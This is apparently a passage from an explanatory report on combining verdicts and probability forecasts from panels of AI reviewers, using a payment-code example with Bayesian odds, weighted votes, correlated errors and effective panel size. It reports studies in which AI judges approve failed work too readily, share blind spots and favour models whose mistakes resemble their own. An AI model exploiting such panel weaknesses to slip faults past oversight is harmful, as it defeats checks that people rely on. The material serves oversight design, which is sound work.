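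Most of the 27 judges still approved too readily. Together they accepted three failed attempts for every successful one they rejected, and the strongest judges accepted about two. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test in which models judge whether answers respect human rights, reports the same tendency in three of its four judges. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, made more mistakes by missing violations than by flagging acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did not. Fanar's ratio was at least 14 to one without examples in the prompt and about five to one with them. These ratios compare counts of mistakes, which depend partly on how many violations the test contains, so they can't replace *s* and *f* in the formula.

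*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the 60% in the payment example look more realistic for software than *CR-Bench-v2* did. The researchers gave review agents 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments, up from a best result of 47.7% five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change, the kind that matters most in the payment example. On private code from a large company, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Because every change contained a bug, the test didn't measure how often the agents object to sound changes.

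An overseer needs to know both the reviewers' catch rate and their false-objection rate, which usually rise together. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden issue also reported more problems that weren't real. If a stricter prompt raised the payment reviewers' catch rate to 80% and their false-objection rate to 20%, a lone objection would leave only a 0.03% chance of a fault, the same as unanimous approval under the old prompt. The company should measure both rates again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

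### Advisers of unequal skill

When advisers differ in skill, each one's verdict multiplies the odds of a fault by its own factor, which is *s* / *f* if it objects and (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*) if it approves. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each verdict adds or subtracts points. In base 2, adding one point doubles the odds and subtracting one point halves them.

| Adviser | Catch rate | False-objection rate | Points if it objects | Points if it approves |
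|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 1% | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Reviewer in the payment example | 60% | 5% | +3.6 | −1.2 |
| Reviewer that rarely objects | 25% | 4% | +2.6 | −0.4 |

A panel might have one specialist and four weaker reviewers that rarely object. If only the specialist objects, the total is about +5.1 points, and the probability of a fault rises from 2% to 41%. If only one of the weaker reviewers objects, the total is about −1.7 points, and the probability falls to 0.6%. The vote is four to one in both cases, so an overseer who sees only the count can't tell a serious warning from a probable false alarm.

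The rule is simpler if each adviser is as accurate on faulty changes as on sound ones. An adviser who is right with probability *p* then gets a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The rule makes the fewest errors of any if the advisers are independent, their accuracies are known and both answers are equally likely at the start. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) expresses the rule as an inequality in which the side with the larger sum of weights wins, however many advisers it has. An adviser who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. The better adviser outweighs five of the weaker ones, whose combined odds are 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, but not six, whose combined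 odds are about 11.4 to 1.

Ignoring such differences can make a panel less accurate than its best member. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a panel of five for which a simple majority does worse than following an expert, and gives two members a weight of 1/3 each and the other three 1/9 each. For example, if the first two are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less than either expert alone, while the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the experts decide when they agree, and the other three decide when the experts split. The log-odds weights lead to the same decisions, so rough weights can be good enough.

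The simpler form doesn't suit the payment example, where an objection is much stronger evidence than an approval. List (2004) explains in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that if jurors are equally accurate with guilty and innocent defendants, only the difference between the two sides' votes counts. A vote of 507 to 493 is then stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 instead of 12. If the two accuracies differ, the margin alone is not enough. In the payment example, one objection and one approval together multiply the odds of a fault by about five instead of cancelling out. If four of these reviewers split two against two, the probability of a fault is 34%.

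### Short track records

The company has to estimate these rates from past cases, and it has few faulty changes to learn from. Suppose a reviewer caught 12 of 20 known faults. The 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. A lone objection would raise the probability of a fault from 2% to 2.6% if all five reviewers were at the low end, but lower it to 0.09% if they were all at the high end. Twenty known faults are too few to tell whether a lone objection means a fault is more or less likely than the base rate.

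Short records can also produce absurd weights. A reviewer that has objected to none of 50 sound changes has an estimated false-objection rate of zero, which would make its next objection infinitely strong evidence. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a weight equal to the adviser's estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight stays finite, but it can't take full advantage of a single highly competent adviser. Another remedy adds one imaginary objection and one imaginary approval to each record. The reviewer's estimated false-objection rate then becomes 1 in 52, or 1.9%. If it also caught 9 of 10 faults, its estimated catch rate becomes 10 in 12, or 83%, and an objection multiplies the odds of a fault by about 43.

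To get more out of a limited number of human labels, Jain and colleagues fitted each judge's two rates and each model's share of valid feedback to the verdicts of all 14 judges on all 14 models. With human labels for five of the models, their estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points on average. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, so comparing the judges with one another couldn't replace checking some of the cases.

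### How often independent advisers disagree

If *n* independent advisers are each right with probability *p*, they are all right with probability *p*^*n* and all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. On a yes-or-no question they disagree in every other case, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, so the probability of disagreement is

1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Five advisers who are each right 90% of the time disagree on about 41% of questions. One adviser disagrees with the other four on 33% of questions, and the panel splits three to two on 8%. An overseer who stopped at every disagreement would stop on about two questions in five, even though the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

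Sasahara and colleagues use "visible dissent" only for splits with at least two advisers on each side, because a single adviser's mistake can explain a lone dissent. They prove that if the advisers are right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than visible dissent in a panel of any size. Below 80%, visible dissent becomes more likely once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and with six if each is right 60% of the time.

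How often is the lone dissenter right? Take three advisers who are each right with probability *p*, and a question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. When they split two to one, either the dissenter alone is right, which has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², or the other two are right, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The dissenter is therefore right with probability

3*p*(1 − *p*)² / (3*p*(1 − *p*)² + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*.

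In a panel of three, the dissenter's vote cancels one of the two opposing votes. If each adviser is right with probability *p*, the remaining vote is wrong, and the dissenter right, with probability 1 − *p*. That is 10% when advisers are right 90% of the time and 30% when they are right 70% of the time. In a panel of five, three opposing votes remain after the cancellation, and the dissenter is right only 0.14% of the time at 90% accuracy and 7.3% at 70%.

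These figures change when the two answers aren't equally likely at the start. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, and each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time on both faulty and sound changes. If one objects and two approve, the probability of a fault is 0.2%. If two object and one approves, it is still only 16%, so the lone approver is right 84% of the time. The 1 − *p* rule gives the lone reviewer a 10% chance of being right in both cases, which is far too high for an objector and far too low for an approver when faults are rare.

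## How shared errors change the value of an objection

AI advisers often miss the same problems, so four approvals usually carry less information than four independent ones would. In the payment example, a change with one objection had only a 0.76% chance of a fault when the reviewers were independent. If the four approving reviewers always gave the same verdict, their approvals would count as one, and the chance would be about 9%. The overseer therefore needs to know how much the approvers' errors overlap, and whether the objector's errors overlap with theirs.

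### Why models err together

Developers train language models on much of the same human writing, so a misconception common in that writing can end up in all the models. Some models are also related, because a company releases several versions of one model or builds on a base model that another company has published. Even unrelated models of similar skill can fail on the same questions, because those questions are too hard for all of them.

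The question itself can also cause shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. All the models got the same five wrong, including one about a government resolution that the prompt didn't contain. In a stress test from Zinner's *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), severe conflicts between instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. If five reviewers all receive the payment change without its configuration file, they will all miss a fault in that file, even if different companies built the reviewers.

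### Two measures of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

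This measure has two weaknesses for an overseer. If one wrong option is tempting, models that have nothing else in common will choose it together more often than they would by chance. And when the only answers are "approve" and "object", two models that are both wrong must agree, so the measure is always 100%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that also works for two answers. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

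κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy as these would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

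CAPA can still understate the overlap on faulty changes, which matters most here, because it pools them with sound ones. If two of the payment reviewers always gave the same verdict on faulty changes but erred independently on sound ones, their κ would be only 0.13, because only 2% of changes are faulty. It would be 0.04 if they erred independently on both. An overseer should measure the overlap separately for faulty and sound cases.

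### Do better models make more similar errors?

Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that, in the Stanford data, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average did so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. In the Hugging Face data, the same gain in accuracy added five points, a shared company nearly seven, and a shared architecture nearly eight.

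The 2026 evidence supports part of this. When Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by how often they chose the same option, the four strongest, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.AI, formed a tight cluster. That is weak evidence of shared errors, because models that are right on 86% to 91% of questions have to agree on most of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the top models' judgments were redundant. Replacing one or two models ranked 1 to 6 in accuracy with models ranked 15 to 32 was enough to raise both a panel's accuracy and its effective size.

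Zinner disputes the usual explanation for shared errors, finding that most of the overlap is what one would expect if the same questions are hard for all models. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498, but after adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. In a separate panel of ten models, a small positive correlation of about 0.07 remained between families. The groups of models that failed together also had almost no relation to the companies that made them.

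Why the reviewers make the same errors matters little to the overseer's calculation. The formula for independent advisers applies only if the reviewers err independently on faulty changes, and they don't if they all miss the hard faults. The reason matters more for the remedy, since adding a reviewer from another company won't help if it finds the same faults hard.

### The effective number of advisers

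The effective number of advisers is the number of independent advisers that would carry about as much information as the actual panel. If every pair of *N* advisers has an error correlation of ρ, it is

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) takes the formula for *N*ₑ, the equivalent number of independent verdicts, from survey statistics. If each verdict has variance σ², the average of *N* independent verdicts has variance σ² / *N*. A correlation of ρ between each pair of verdicts raises that variance to σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*. Setting this equal to σ² / *N*ₑ gives *N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

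As the panel grows, *N*ₑ approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only about two independent ones. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The 32-judge study supports this, with an effective size of 1.97 to 2.23 across three tasks.

With a correlation of 0.5, the four approvals in the payment example count as *N*ₑ = 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent approvals. Each independent approval multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.42, so the four approvals multiply them by 0.42 to the power 1.6, or 0.25. The objection multiplies them by 12. Together, the approvals and the objection triple the odds from 0.020 to 0.061, a probability of about 6%.

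| Correlation among the four approvers | Effective number of approvals | Probability of a fault after the lone objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.76% |
| 0.13 | 2.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.3% |

A correlation of 0.13 brings the probability back to the base rate of 2%. At higher correlations, the objection outweighs all four approvals.

Measured correlations are usually much higher. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model each question several times and treated its answers as a jury. On one set of questions, the correlation between a model's answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five answers are worth only 1.04 independent ones. A single answer from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and a jury of five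 of its answers was right 48.2% of the time. Juries made up of different models also did worse than they would have if their answers had been independent.

Li and Hai, in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They assumed that each model forms a hidden score and approves if the score passes a cutoff. The scores of open models from different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. When the same model was asked again, the median correlation was 1.00.

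A correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the verdicts, so it doesn't belong in the formula for *N*ₑ. For advisers that each catch half of the faults, a score correlation of 0.60 corresponds to about 0.41 between verdicts, which would give roughly a 5% chance of a fault in the payment example. Li and Hai also show what happens to a majority vote as such a panel grows without limit. If each adviser is right with probability *p*, the majority's error rate approaches

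Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

where ρ is now the score correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 80% and ρ at 0.6, one adviser is wrong 20% of the time and an infinite panel about 14%.

### Strong reviewers, weak panels

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., December 2026) compared AI reviewers with human ones on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but a panel of eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and all eight together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models, but none both made the judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

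This study judges the models against human opinion. As Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out, the main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be cases where the human reviewers were mistaken. But the models also failed together on the Colombian law questions, whose answers experts had checked. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

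Manrique and colleagues attribute this result to correlated errors, but weak members also contributed, since the least accurate model scored only 57.7%. Fifteen models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so the gap between that figure and the actual result shows the effect of correlation. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

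### Why one correlation is not enough

The effective number gives only an approximate answer. An exact answer requires knowing how often each combination of verdicts occurs on faulty changes and on sound ones. Two panels with the same correlation can call for opposite responses to a lone objection.

Suppose that certain reviewers all miss the same quarter of faults, perhaps because those faults lie in an outside system that the reviewers know nothing about. Each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other faults, so its overall catch rate, *s*, is still 60%. The reviewers also err independently on sound changes. Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula for the correlation in such a case divides the variance of the catch rate from fault to fault by *s*(1 − *s*), which here gives 0.12 / 0.24, or 0.5.

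| Who has the blind spot | Probability of a fault after a lone objection | After unanimous approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (independent errors) | 0.76% | 0.03% |
| The four approvers but not the objector | 7.0% | 0.26% |
| All five reviewers | 0.05% | 0.66% |

Correlated errors among the approvers make a lone objection more important only if the objector can see what they can't. If only the approvers have the blind spot, the approximation of 5.8% is close to the exact 7.0%. If the objector has it too, the approximation is more than a hundred times too high, because the objector could then have seen only a visible fault, and four reviewers who each catch 80% of visible faults are very unlikely to have all missed it.

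The effective number also doesn't measure bias that all the advisers share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked up to 30 copies of a model for rough estimates of quantities, biases shared by the copies accounted for about 87% of the squared error. Averaging the estimates reduced the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by only about 6%.

### How shared errors move the best threshold

Correlation between advisers' votes changes how much evidence a vote count provides. In the next table, the votes have a correlation of 0.5 on both faulty and sound changes, because some faults are easier to catch than others and some sound changes look more suspicious than others. The calculation uses the beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of an objection varies from case to case. Yang, Hou and Yang used this distribution to predict the accuracy of their repeated-model juries, with a median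 error of less than one percentage point. Assuming independence gave median errors of eight to nine points.

| Reviewers objecting, out of five | Probability of a fault if errors are independent | If their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.76% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 86% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 19% |
| 5 | Above 99.9% | 39% |

When the advisers' errors are correlated, the first objection matters more and each further one adds less. The best number of objections to require before stopping can therefore rise or fall. If a needless stop costs $40,000 and a fault costs $1 million, the company should stop at two objections when errors are independent but at one when they are correlated. If a needless stop costs $100,000 instead, correlation raises the threshold from two objections to three.

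Li and Hai tested how much correlated errors matter in practice. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of their cases, then chose thresholds for the other half. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. On their scale, majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by how bad each of the two mistakes is, while assuming the models' errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Adding the correlations reduced it to 50.77. An overseer with little time should therefore work out how bad each mistake is before estimating the correlations.

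### When the objector is the odd one out

Sometimes an adviser is the only one to object because it repeatedly makes an error that the others don't. For example, one of the payment reviewers might object to almost any change that uses an old logging library, whether or not the change is sound. If the other four approve because they don't make this error, their agreement is a reason to discount the objection.

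A reviewer's overall false-objection rate doesn't show whether its errors are concentrated in one kind of change. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objected to 49 of 980 sound code changes, and 40 of those objections were to the 98 changes that used a particular library. Its false-objection rate is 41% on changes that use the library and 1% on the rest. If it catches 60% of faults in both groups and the other reviewers err independently, the chance of a fault when it alone objects is 0.09% for changes that use the library and 3.6% for the rest. Calculating from its overall record gives 0.76%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

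To find such a quirk, the overseer can go through the reviewer's past objections and record the subject, type of file, stated reason and outcome of each. If nearly all the objections of one kind proved wrong, that suggests a quirk. The overseer should also check sound changes that the reviewer approved, because a library that appears in most objections may appear in most changes too. Anyone who examines enough features will find one that looks suspicious by chance, so it's best to find the pattern in older cases and test it on newer ones.

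The share of lone objections that each reviewer makes is another clue. Five equally good and independent reviewers would each make about a fifth of them. A reviewer that makes half of them either has a quirk or catches faults that the others can't, and we can tell which by checking whether its objections turned out to be right.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applied a similar check to three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that assessed AI-written reviews of scientific papers. It counted how often the judge from the same family as the review's author was the lone dissenter in a two-to-one split, and also looked for favouritism in the judges' verdicts. On average, the judges didn't favour their own family's reviews. The audit notes that comparing verdicts would not detect a preference shared by all three judges. Tests of this kind can show how one adviser differs from the others,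 but they miss any habit the whole panel shares.

Asking the objector again won't show whether its objection is a quirk of that model. Repeated answers from one model are highly correlated, so a second answer will probably repeat the objection, and the overseer shouldn't count it twice.

### When unanimity is suspicious

If all five reviewers have the blind spot described above, a change they all approve is about 14 times as likely to be faulty as one that draws a single objection. This is because faults in the blind spot draw no objections, while faults the reviewers can see draw four on average. Unanimous approval still lowers the probability of a fault from the base rate of 2% to 0.66%.

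Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval with one objection whenever errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In one of their examples, nine advisers each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. When their errors are correlated in this way, approval by all nine is weaker evidence than approval by eight. Good proposals usually draw at least one mistaken objection, so complete agreement can be a sign that something has misled the whole panel.

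Real panels agree on wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions; independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Half of those mistakes came from seeing a contradiction between two statements where there was none.

The material that advisers read can also produce false unanimity. Wei and colleagues had nine models decide whether to accept each conference paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human-written ones. An overseer should be wary of unanimous approval when every adviser worked from the same summary, particularly if a model wrote it.

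The company can check how often all five payment reviewers approve a change, even without knowing which changes were faulty. This rate would be about 76% if the reviewers erred independently and 94% if they always gave the same verdict. A rate near 94% would show that they rarely differ. However, most of the changes counted are sound, so a rate near 76% wouldn't rule out that the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

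### Choosing advisers whose approval adds information

A company that wants to add a reviewer should test how well the new reviewer catches the faults that the present ones miss, because an overall catch rate can be misleading. The test needs past cases with known outcomes, and a company with few real faults can add planted ones. Li and Hai, for example, made small changes to working programs and kept only the altered programs that failed an official test. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the company should keep the two sets of results separate.

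Suppose the current reviewer catches 60 of 100 known faults. The company is considering two candidates, each of which objects to 5% of the sound changes that the current reviewer approves.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of all 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Faults caught, out of the 40 that the present reviewer misses | 4 | 20 |
| Effect of its approval on the odds of a fault, once the present reviewer has approved | × 0.95 | × 0.53 |
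| Effect of its objection in the same situation | × 2 | × 10 |
| Probability of a fault if it alone objects | 1.7% | 7.9% |

Candidate A has the better record, but it mostly repeats what the present reviewer already does, so its approval adds almost nothing. Candidate B's approval nearly halves the odds of a fault, and its lone objection is worth five times as much as A's. Among changes that the present reviewer has approved, a candidate's approval multiplies the odds of a fault by the share of faulty changes it approves divided by the share of sound changes it approves. A result close to 1 means that the approval carries almost no information. Forty faults that the present reviewer missed are enough to separate these two candidates, since the 95% confidence intervals for their catch rates are 4% to 23% for A and 35% to 65% for B, but forty would not be enough to separate candidates that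 caught 10 and 14 of them.

After adding a reviewer, the company should repeat the test with the faults that the enlarged panel still misses, then confirm its final choice on cases it did not use in the selection. Choosing a model from a different developer does not replace this test. Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and failing together on bad cases after they adjusted for skill and type of task. Changing what the reviewers read may not be enough either. Zinner predicted that varying how models received evidence would help more than replacing one of the models, but two tests contradicted this prediction.

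If an AI model wrote the proposal, the company should also test how well each candidate spots faults in that model's work. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama had scored 51%.

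## When advisers give probabilities instead of verdicts

An "approve" or "object" doesn't show how sure a reviewer is, so the company might ask each one for the probability of a fault. Suppose four of the payment reviewers answer 5% and the fifth answers 60%. The standard ways of combining these forecasts give results from 3% to 16%, and the right answer can be far outside that range.

### Four standard rules

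The median is the middle forecast, and the mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by five. Forecasters also average log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is −2.94 for 5% and 0.41 for 60%. The average for four forecasts of 5% and one of 60% is (4 × −2.94 + 0.41) / 5 = −2.27, which converts to a probability of 9.3%. *Extremizing* multiplies this average by a number greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −3.41, or a probability of 3.2%.

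| Rule | Result if the fifth forecast is 60% | Result if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16% | 24% |
| Average in log-odds | 9.3% | 19% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 3.2% | 10% |

The choice of rule can change the decision. A fault costs $1 million. If a needless stop costs $40,000, the company should stop the change when the probability of a fault exceeds 3.8%, and every rule except extremizing gives a probability above that. If a needless stop costs $150,000, the threshold is 13%, and only the mean exceeds it.

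Tests that only count right and wrong answers can miss such differences. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that for any two forecasts, the mean, the average in log-odds and the product of the odds all fall on the same side of 50%. A test that checks only which side of 50% the result is on would therefore give all three rules the same score.

### What each rule assumes about the outlier

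The median doesn't depend on how far the fifth forecast is from the others. That makes sense if an outlier is usually a mistake. Even two forecasts of 60% would leave the median at 5%, so on this panel the median works much like a majority vote.

Tammet and colleagues show that the mean is correct when each forecast describes a different possible situation and only one of those situations is real. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. In the payment case, taking the mean amounts to giving each reviewer a one-in-five chance of having understood the change correctly.

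Averaging log-odds is correct when all the forecasts rest on the same evidence. It is also correct when the advisers have independent evidence but exaggerate what it shows, with each member of a panel of five stating log-odds five times too large. The rule is sensitive to probabilities near zero, as *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) points out, so one overconfident approving reviewer can cancel much of an objection. If one of the four approving reviewers answered 0.1% instead of 5%, the average in log-odds would fall from 9.3% to 4.4%, while the mean would only fall from 16% to 15%.

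Extremizing assumes that the advisers hold different evidence, so their average is more cautious than the combined evidence warrants. It improved scores in the forecasting tournaments that Tammet and colleagues cite. But it treats 50% as the neutral point, which for payment changes is the base rate of 2%. If the reviewers knew the base rate, even those who answered 5% had found something slightly suspicious. Extremizing by the same factor away from 2% gives 19% instead of 3.2%.

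A missing answer can also look like an outlier. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that records a failed run as 50%. When the other four runs say 95%, one failure lowers the mean by about nine percentage points, or by about four if the forecasts are averaged in log-odds. If the fifth payment reviewer crashed and the software filled in 50%, the mean would be 14%, almost as high as with a real objection, so the software should leave the answer blank.

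### When every rule fails

Now suppose the fifth reviewer read everything the other four read, plus the log of past outages. If it weighs evidence as well as they do, its 60% should be the final estimate. The other reviewers know strictly less, and they would presumably have answered about 60% too if they had seen the log. All four rules give a number far below 60%.

A cleverer formula wouldn't help, because the same five numbers can call for very different answers:

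| What the reviewers know | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| All five read the same material and the fifth made a blunder | 5% |
| The fifth knows everything the others know, plus the log | 60% |
| Each has independent evidence and started from the 2% base rate | 98.5% |
| Each has independent evidence and started from 50% | About 0.001% |

The last two rows follow from multiplying the odds, as in the calculation for verdicts. Evidence that moves a reviewer from 2% to 5% multiplies the odds of a fault by 2.6, and evidence that moves one from 2% to 60% multiplies them by 73.5. Combining the evidence from four reviewers of the first kind and one of the second makes a fault nearly certain. But a reviewer that started from 50% and ended at 5% has found strong evidence that the change is sound. The company should therefore tell every reviewer the base rate and count it only once in the calculation.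 Tammet and colleagues show that simply multiplying two forecasts' odds counts it twice.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, prove that any method using only votes and confidence can fail, even if everybody reasons perfectly. They construct two yes-or-no questions. On each, two thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and one third vote no with 83% confidence, but the correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other. The questions differ in how likely "yes" was at the start and in how many people would vote yes if it were correct or incorrect, and the votes and confidence levels don't show either.

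The overseer can find the missing information in the record of what each reviewer read, then give the log to the other four and ask again. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a supervising agent tries to resolve disagreements between individual forecasts. This worked substantially better than averaging the forecasts.

### Weights from past accuracy

A company with records of past forecasts can give better forecasters more weight. One common method is to multiply each forecast by a weight and add the results, using the weights that would have given the lowest Brier score on past cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With a weight of 0.4 for the fifth reviewer and 0.15 for each of the others, the combined forecast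 would be 27% instead of 16%.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested learned weights for combining forecasts from 70 language models. They formed 1,121 pairs of models that were each less accurate than the best model in their group. With learned weights, 28.1% of the pairs matched or beat that best model, compared with 6.2% with a simple mean. Combining three to five models instead of two brought little further improvement.

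Learning these weights required many resolved questions, about 500 to 1,500 per group. Peng and colleagues also split the questions at random, using half to learn the weights and half to test them. Closely related questions could therefore land in both halves, which probably made the weights look better than they would on new questions.

The result was weaker with fewer past questions to learn from. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, learned weights for 15 models from 160 prediction-market questions and tested them on 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended. The mean forecast scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better), both worse than always answering 50%. Averaging in log-odds did even worse. The learned weights scored 0.241, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

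The size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy and was more closely related to how independent its errors were, with a correlation of 0.48. Nine models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven also found that a formula using only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's scored 0.243. That formula can't give a result below 27% or above 73%, so some of the improvement probably came from avoiding extreme forecasts.

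Old questions can also misrepresent a model's accuracy, because the model may have seen the outcomes in training. Claude Opus ranked second of the 15 models on Douven's initial questions but ninth on the newer ones, while a small Llama model rose from 14th to sixth. A company that scores reviewers on famous public bugs could misjudge them for the same reason, so its own recent cases are a better basis for weights.

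The number of cases needed to tell two advisers apart depends on how much their accuracy differs. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, the gap becomes statistically significant after about 40 cases. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 530 cases. Rare faults make this harder, since 500 payment changes contain only about ten faults. It seems sensible to start with equal weights and change them slowly. A weight reflects how a reviewer usually performs, so it doesn't account for the reviewer having read a log this time that the others haven't.

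### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that needs no past record. It selects the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of other respondents would say yes. Most people wrongly said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. Because both groups predicted many yes votes, the actual share of yes votes fell below the average prediction. "No" was therefore more common than predicted, so the method selects it.

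The same method keeps the majority's answer when the majority is right. When people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, more of them correctly answered yes than the group had predicted, so the method also gives yes.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. Results varied by subject, with errors falling by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

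The mathematical guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The number of respondents is unlimited.
- Given the true answer, their private information is independent.
- They share the same background knowledge and know how votes would divide if each answer were true.

Prelec and colleagues used groups of 12 to 51 people, so the method can work with far fewer than the theory requires. It can also tolerate some poor predictions. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the economist Aurelien Baillon points out that if people have no idea what others think and guess an even split, the method selects the majority's answer.

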